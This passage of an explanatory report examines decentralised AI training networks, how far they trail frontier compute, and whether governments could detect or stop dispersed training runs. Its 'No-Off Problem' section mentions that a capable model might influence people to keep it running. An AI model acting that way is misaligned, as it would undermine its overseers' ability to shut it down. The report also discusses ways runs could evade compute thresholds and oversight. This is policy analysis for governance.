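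Anyone could join without permission, but each participant needed at least eight B200s, some of Nvidia's most powerful chips. Cruz estimates that renting them costs about $50 an hour, or $1,200 a day, and says almost nobody can join on those terms. At least 70 participants contributed at some point, and an average of 16.9 contributed to each round.

To catch cheats, a program called a validator tested a sample of the submitted updates to see whether each reduced the model's loss. It also assigned each participant some of the training text. If an update helped more with other text than with the assigned text, its sender had probably copied somebody else's work. The validator then chose which updates to include. Participants exchanged updates through Cloudflare's storage service, so the run depended on one company's servers as well as on the validator.

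The reported communication times seem too short for ordinary connections. Lidin and colleagues say a 20-minute round of training needed only 70 seconds of communication, with 20 participants limited to 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. But a compressed update for a model of this size is about 2 gigabytes, and downloading one from each of the 19 other participants at 500 megabits per second takes ten minutes. The figures would be consistent if the limit applied to each of a participant's eight GPUs, but each participant would then have needed a connection of about 4 gigabits per second, which few homes have.

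Google has shown that training can also be spread over a few distant data centres. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model trained across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In tests of the method on Google's Gemma 4 models, average accuracy was 64.1%, against 64.4% with conventional training. In a simulation with many hardware failures, the method spent 88% of the computing time on useful training, compared with 27% for the conventional method.

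This was a technical success for dispersed training, but Google owned all the machines and didn't have to deal with strangers or cheating. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) argues that AI policy discussions should distinguish such projects from those that rely on public contributions. It also says that no training network had become fully decentralised by mid-2025. Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B came closer by letting strangers take part, but each still had a gatekeeper.

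### How far behind the frontier are they?

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computing than the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. The internet runs had been growing faster, by about 20 times a year since 2020, compared with 5 times a year for frontier models. If both trends continued, the gap would close in

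ln(1,000) ÷ ln(20 ÷ 5) ≈ 5 years.

Epoch AI's own figure is five and a half years, probably because it used unrounded numbers. Epoch AI doubted the trend would last and concluded that training over the internet would not catch up this decade.

Internet training seems to have grown more slowly in 2026 than the earlier trend. The largest internet runs in Epoch AI's comparison used up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP. At the trend rate of 20-fold growth a year, the largest run would have reached about 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026, but Covenant-72B used 4.8 × 10^23. Developers rarely publish how much compute their newest models used, but if frontier training kept growing at its earlier rate, the gap between it and internet training is now around 5,000-fold and would take about six years to close. One year's results are weak evidence of a lasting slowdown, since a single large run could restore the trend.

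BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported plans for a trillion-parameter training run on the network that produced Covenant-72B. If the model used all its parameters for every token and was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, training it would take about 250 times as much computation as training Covenant-72B did.

The gap in speed between Covenant's network and the largest data centres may be even larger than Epoch AI thought. Epoch AI estimated that the network performed 9 × 10^17 useful operations per second, about 300 times fewer than the largest data centres. But in each round of training Covenant-72B, an average participant processed 30 batches of 192 passages, each 2,048 tokens long. With an average of 16.9 participants and rounds of about 21 minutes, that comes to roughly 7 × 10^16 operations per second, or more than 4,000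 times fewer. Epoch AI may have counted capacity that did not contribute to this run.

### Could volunteers close the gap?

The world has plenty of AI hardware. Epoch AI estimated the total stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and the largest data centre had less than 2% of it. It is unclear how much of the rest people would contribute to a shared project.

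The largest volunteer computing project so far was Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move. At its peak it had about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million ordinary processors, according to Kryś and colleagues. Epoch AI puts its top speed at 2.43 × 10^18 floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. At that speed, it would perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, similar to the amount used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

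Folding@home could use so many home computers because its simulations split into pieces that volunteers' machines could run almost independently, returning each result when it was ready. Kryś and colleagues warn that its speed therefore doesn't translate directly into AI training. Suppose data centres train at 30% of their hardware's top speed, as Epoch AI assumes, and Folding@home's hardware reached 63% of that efficiency, as Pluralis's network did. It would then perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in the 100 days, eight times as much as Covenant-72B used but still far less than frontier models use.

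In its more optimistic comparison, Epoch AI values the equipment behind Bitcoin mining at about $30 billion, enough to build an AI data centre that could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. This compares only budgets, since mining chips cannot train models. People put that much money into mining because miners earn a reward for each block, whereas a model that anyone can copy for free gives investors little to sell. Avraham and colleagues want to keep the complete weights out of every contributor's hands so that the group can charge for using the model. Nobody has yet shown that such a scheme can attract money on Bitcoin's scale.

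### Reinforcement learning divides more easily

Developers use a growing share of their computing for reinforcement learning, which follows the initial training on text. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and the developer updates the model to favor the kinds of answer that scored higher. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem* notes that generating these attempts is easier to divide than the initial training.

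Each attempt at a problem is independent of the others, so a volunteer's computer can download the current model, work alone and send back the text. An attempt of 10,000 tokens is only about 40 kilobytes. The download is much larger, at 64 gigabytes for a 32-billion-parameter model, but every participant needs the same file, and BitTorrent was built to distribute large files to many people. Training still works if a participant's copy is a few updates old.

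In 2025 the company Prime Intellect used this method to train INTELLECT-2. More than 800 machines generated attempts, and a smaller group used the results to update the model. Epoch AI reports that generating the attempts took four times as much computing as the updates, so about four-fifths of the work could be widely dispersed, but the rest was still tightly coupled. A project with a hundred times as much computing would need a hundred times as much tightly coupled computing, unless it found a way to disperse the updates too.

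INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, a model that the Chinese company Alibaba had already trained, so it avoided the most tightly coupled stage of training. It is unclear how much the extra training helped. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B, though the use of scattered machines may not have been the cause. Prime Intellect trained its successor, INTELLECT-3, centrally.

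Reinforcement learning also leaves a great deal of control with whoever updates the model, because they choose the problems, score the attempts and decide which results to use. Hundreds of people may supply most of the computing power and have no say in what the model learns.

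## Could a government find and stop a dispersed AI training run?

Each of the internet training runs described above depended on one organisation to admit participants or combine their work, so a government with authority over that organisation could have stopped the run. The developers of these networks want to remove that dependence. Their backers hope this would prevent any single government from controlling AI. Some researchers fear that nobody could then stop a dangerous model.

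### The case for AI outside state control

In June 2026, after the AI company Anthropic shut down a model in a dispute over export controls, Jake Brukhman, the founder of the investment firm CoinFund, argued that the episode showed how directly a government can control the most advanced AI (Stephanie, *CoinFund founder says Anthropic order proves AI control risk*). Live Bitcoin News paraphrases him as calling decentralised networks the only viable counterweight.

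Brukhman has a financial interest in this. *Our Investment in Pluralis*, by Brukhman, Braathen and Sharma, says that CoinFund backed Pluralis in 2024 and co-led its next funding round. Fortune (2025) described investors as willing to back the company even if it was unlikely to succeed.

Alexander Long, the founder of Pluralis, gives the fullest statement of the idea in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024). He proposes that people who contribute computing power should own a share of the model they train. He doubts that unpaid volunteers could ever compete with large companies, but thinks paid contributors could. Bitcoin miners, who are also paid, drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, roughly 70 times as much as the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024 would draw. This comparison favours networks, because it measures electricity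 rather than useful computing and because companies have since begun building gigawatt data centres.

*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) explains that governments can regulate AI through computing hardware because they can find it, count it and deny people access to it, and because few firms supply it. A network of ordinary computers would weaken all of these advantages.

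Kryś and colleagues see some merit in collective ownership because it could make people and smaller countries less dependent on a few AI companies, but they take no position on whether decentralisation is good overall. They distinguish between distributed and decentralised training. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates several distant sites, so a government that knows about the project can order that organisation to stop. In decentralised training, the community provides the machines and there is no central coordinator to receive the order.

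### The No-Off Problem

Long considers the difficulty of stopping a collectively run model the main risk of his own proposal. A company can shut down a model by cutting the power to its servers, but a collectively run model keeps working as long as the remaining machines hold all of its parts. To stop it, nearly all participants would have to withdraw at about the same time. Those who left would give up income, and others would have a reason to replace them. Long adds that a sufficiently capable model might influence people to keep it running.

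The number of machines a government would have to remove depends on how many hold each part. Suppose a model has seven parts, as in Pluralis's 2026 run, and k machines hold each one. If a government removes a fraction q of the machines at random, the chance that every part survives somewhere is

(1 − q^k)^7.

With 40 machines holding each part, the model has a 90% chance of surviving the loss of nine machines in ten, compared with 5% if only 10 machines hold each part. A government that knew which machines held which part would need to reach only the machines for a single part.

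Saved copies would make the model much easier to restore. But Long wants to prevent anyone from extracting all the weights, so the contributors can charge for access. His design could therefore be easier to destroy than an ordinary published model, which someone can restore from a single disk.

A published model still needs powerful hardware to serve many users. Kryş and colleagues point out that this hardware is usually in data centres, where a government can intervene. That may become less true. *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that many installations, each too small to detect, could together do as much work as a large one. As a fallback, it proposes regulating the chips.

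Long suggests that outsiders could stop a dangerous training run by joining it and submitting harmful updates until the model stopped improving. If 999 participants submit a change of 1 for some parameter and one submits −1,000,000, the simple average is about −999. Networks can defend against this by discarding extreme values, and one method Long cites tolerates up to about 9% dishonest participants, though it doesn't work for models split between machines. AI training is more vulnerable to this kind of sabotage than BitTorrent, where false data is easy to detect. Better checking would protect a network from vandals, but it would also block deliberate sabotage of a dangerous run, which Long says might leave only physical measures such as cutting communications.

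He still believes his proposal would make AI safer overall. The training data and methods would be public, nobody could take the weights and strip out the safeguards, and companies and countries would have less reason to race if they could share a model. These benefits depend heavily on how the owners behave. They would profit from a more capable model, as a company's shareholders do, and might vote against expensive precautions. Even with public training data, nobody would know exactly how the finished model will act.

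### Chip controls and smuggling

Controls on hardware would affect AI training much more than Tor or file sharing, and about as much as Bitcoin mining. Nvidia dominates the design of advanced AI chips, and TSMC manufactures most of them and also makes mining chips. *Chip-Smuggling Indictment Highlights Nvidia's Supply Chain and Export Challenges* (Hart, 2026) describes TSMC's advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, as the tightest bottleneck in AI hardware in 2026.

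Nobody has tried a worldwide embargo on mining machines, but the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Enforcement has been mixed. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a senior vice president of the server maker Super Micro and two others with smuggling (Associated Press, *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence*, 2026). Prosecutors allege that a company in South-East Asia ordered $2.5 billion worth of servers, that at least $510 million worth went on to China, and that the defendants used false documents and dummy equipment to deceive auditors. Super Micro was not charged and said the alleged conduct broke its rules.

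Hart reports a later indictment over another $300 million of servers. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts five US prosecutions by December. It also says the Commerce Department would require licences to ship advanced chips to five countries, with an exception for US-based businesses. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation which found that some Chinese-owned firms in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in South-East Asia. That doesn't establish that the chips reached China or that anyone broke the law.

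Prosecutions cover only the smuggling that investigators have found. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

How well chip controls work depends on the size of the project. If a server with eight advanced chips costs $300,000, the $510 million in the Super Micro case would buy about 13,600 chips. Covenant-72B used about a hundredth of that number on average, with roughly 17 participants running eight chips each. But 13,600 chips is less than 5% of the 300,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted at one of the largest data centres in late 2025. Controls that let this many chips through can still hold back a rival country's biggest projects, but they would not stop a network as small as Covenant's.

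The controls also reflect trade policy, which can change quickly. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China. The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) notes that the Justice Department announced a major smuggling case, Operation Gatekeeper, on the same day.

Most potential participants live in countries where buying these chips is legal. To stop them, their own governments would have to restrict who may own or use AI chips. A general ban on GPUs would do far more collateral damage than a ban on mining machines, because people also use GPUs for games, film production, medicine and scientific research. A government could limit the damage by restricting only data-centre chips, but people could still train smaller models on home computers.

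GPUs are also easier to redeploy than ASICs. A miner under threat from the state can only hide an ASIC, move it or sell it to another miner, whereas a GPU owner can leave a training network and rent the same machine to an animation studio that afternoon. This flexibility can help networks recruit replacements among people who already own suitable machines. But participants also have less to lose by leaving, so a modest fine that would not persuade a miner to abandon an expensive ASIC might drive out many GPU owners.

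### Electricity and internet traffic

A small training network is harder to detect from its electricity use than a mining operation. If the 330 machines in the Pluralis run had all worked at once and drawn half a kilowatt each, they would have drawn 165 kilowatts in total. The mining site in Kazakhstan had a capacity of 180 megawatts, over a thousand times as much. An electricity company could hardly distinguish one of the Pluralis machines from a computer running a demanding game.

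Large projects are harder to hide if they remain in data centres. Kryś and colleagues say the biggest training runs already need well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households use. Companies can divide this load among several sites, but they still need grid connections and building permits, and they employ many people who know about the project.

A training network is easier to detect from its internet traffic than a Tor user is. Avraham and colleagues estimated that a contributor to the Pluralis run might need 113 to 186 megabits per second in the worst case. Sustained all day, even the lower rate adds up to 1.2 terabytes. An internet provider would notice that much data from a home, but could not be sure what it was for. Some training methods also need much less data.

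A government can investigate an open network more easily by joining it. Investigators already join BitTorrent swarms to collect IP addresses. In the Pluralis system, machines that hold the same part of the model announce themselves in a shared directory to find one another. A participant working for the police could read that directory too. The state could then block the addresses or ask local internet providers for the customers' names, as France does with file sharers. This makes an open training network about as exposed as BitTorrent and more exposed than Tor, whose users can't see one another's addresses.

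A state can usually enforce these measures only within its own territory. If one country disconnects its participants, a well-designed network can send their work to participants elsewhere and continue training more slowly.

### Coordinators, code and developers

The coordinator is the weakest point in today's networks. Avraham and colleagues write that their run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes". Volunteers could hold only the middle parts of the model, while Pluralis ran the first and last. The company's machines also did all the averaging so that an unreliable volunteer could not spoil it. A court order against Pluralis would have ended the run even if every volunteer had wanted to continue.

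The Pluralis run resembled Napster more than BitTorrent in that the volunteers could not have continued elsewhere without the parts that only the company held. Miners who leave a pool, by contrast, can keep mining.

A government could also try to get the code taken down. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where many programmers publish their work, removed Tornado Cash's code when the program came under US sanctions and restored it about six weeks later. Pluralis publishes its code there too. Removing it would have little lasting effect, because anyone with a copy can publish it again, as FrostWire's developers did with LimeWire's code. But people who have only the code must start training from scratch, while a BitTorrent user with an old copy of the program can use it immediately.

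The developers of distributed training networks are easy to find because, unlike Bitcoin's anonymous inventor, they publish research under their own names, run registered companies and raise money from investors. Kryś and colleagues estimated that the main start-ups had raised about $145 million by mid-2025. The prosecutions over Tornado Cash show that developers can face prison for a service they can't switch off. But most countries don't have laws that would make training a model a crime.

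### Who would pay the participants?

Bitcoin's software pays miners automatically for valid blocks. A training network needs a way to judge whose work was useful, and Long acknowledges that nobody has an efficient way to prove that a participant performed a large training calculation correctly. Even computers run by honest participants can produce slightly different results from the same data because they round numbers in a different order.

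One way to deter fake results is to require a deposit and check a random sample of the work. Suppose a batch costs $1 to compute and the network checks one batch in a hundred. A cheater saves $1 on each batch but loses the deposit once every hundred batches on average, so the deposit has to be about $100 to make cheating unprofitable. Participants must then risk money as well as lend their machines.

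The network also needs a source of income. Some networks pay in their own tokens, whose value depends on demand. A government can forbid exchanges to list a token or banks to deal with the company behind it. Bitcoin is also exposed to pressure on exchanges, but people buy it for saving and payments, and it already has a large market. A training network's token is supposed to get its value from a model that customers will pay to use. Many of those customers would be businesses, which would probably obey a ban.

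When China closed its Bitcoin mines, the remaining miners' share of the rewards rose. In a token network with a fixed daily payout, the remaining participants would benefit in the same way only if the token kept its value. If a ban also frightened away customers, they might receive more tokens but earn less money overall.

A dispute in April 2026 showed how fragile such a payment system can be. Covenant AI, which had trained Covenant-72B on the Bittensor network, announced it was leaving. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'*, Covenant's founder accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of suspending token payments to the company's projects and pressuring it with large token sales. Steeves said he had no power to suspend the payments (The Block, *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*, 2026). Bittensor's token fell by 15%, which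 cut the value of everyone's rewards.

It is unclear who was right about the payments. But index.vn reports that Bittensor's governance documents gave top-level permissions to a "Triumvirate" of employees at its foundation. If so, a government might need to influence only a few people to change the network's rules.

### Proposals to regulate dispersed training

Several laws apply extra rules to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, such as 10^25 operations in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 in California's SB 53. Spreading a run over many buildings doesn't lower the total, but it may make the total harder for a regulator to discover. This problem hasn't yet arisen with the open networks, since Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the European threshold.

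A treaty that Aaron Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025 would go much further. It would ban initial training above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of runs between 10^22 and 10^24, a range that includes INTELLECT-1, Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B. Owners would also have to register any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Eight B200s, the minimum for taking part in Covenant-72B, would slightly exceed that threshold, but a home computer would be far below it.

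In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) tests the treaty with a computer model. He concludes that a well-funded developer could exceed every existing or proposed training threshold using sites too small to require registration, though at a higher cost than in one data centre. His conclusion is a long extrapolation for the largest projects, because the efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 copies of an AI model. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers also wrote the treaty proposal.

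The treaty could even make slow training more attractive. When chips, methods and budgets improve quickly, a long run is wasteful, because a rival can start later with better equipment and finish first. Rahman uses a formula for the longest worthwhile run,

time = 1 ÷ (growth rate of hardware + software + spending).

At recent rates, this gives about four and a half months. A treaty that slowed all three would extend it to about two years, long enough for weaker equipment to do a lot of work. A longer project would also give informants and inspectors more time to discover it.

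Rahman rates six possible responses. These are his judgements, since nobody has tested any of them against a hidden training run.

| Measure | Effect on private developers | Effect on states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Traffic monitoring by internet providers | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
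| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
| Registration based on memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

He recommends the last four. A register would record who owns each chip, and the chip could help to confirm its location by answering messages from servers at known places. Data travels through optical fibre at roughly 200,000 kilometres per second, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be no more than

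200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometres away.

Several servers could narrow this down. But today's chips lack this feature, and many could not get it through an update, so the gap would last until owners replaced them.

The memory rule would make owners register groups of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Rahman estimates that this would raise the cost of an illegal run of 10^25 operations by about half. Most research workstations and film studios would remain exempt.

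Whistleblower rewards might be the quickest measure to introduce. The US Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report violations of chip export controls. Rahman wants similar rewards for reports of illegal training, since a company with hundreds of sites must trust many employees with the secret. Rewards would be less effective against a foreign government that can keep its staff quiet.

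All these proposals work better against a company hiding its own machines than against volunteers with one GPU each. A register of large groups of chips would miss the volunteers, and it is unclear who in a fully decentralised network should report the total. Kryś and colleagues suggest making cloud companies verify their customers and monitor how they use rented machines, but say work on this is too slow. They also expect export controls to remain useful, because low-communication methods change how people can use chips but do not reduce the number they need.

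### Surveillance and the loss of a check

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the internet scholar Milton Mueller argues that computing for AI is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require unrealistic control over computers in general. His argument is too strong for the largest models, because governments can regulate advanced data-centre chips without regulating laptops. It would become more convincing if home computers could train models that governments consider dangerous.

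Other critics worry about the harm that effective controls could do. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, argued in 2023 that licensing and surveillance of AI development would concentrate power in governments and a few approved companies. Girish Sastry and colleagues, who made an influential case in 2024 for governing computing power, acknowledged that doing so could threaten privacy and centralise power.

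Offline licensing, one proposal that Rahman discusses, would require chips to obtain a new licence from an authority from time to time or stop working. The authority could use this to shut down an illegal training run, but it could also refuse licences to a newspaper, an opposition party or a foreign university. It would have the kind of remote control over other people's machines that caused alarm when a researcher found it in Bitmain's miners. Rahman rates the burden of a chip register as "low", but seems to assume that governments would use the information only for its stated purpose.

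An international body with narrow powers might be less dangerous than one government with a private list of every large computer. But the body would be harder to set up, and rival states would have to trust its inspectors. Kryś and colleagues allow that decentralised AI may need no intervention if it stays far enough behind the leading models and society develops good defences in the meantime.
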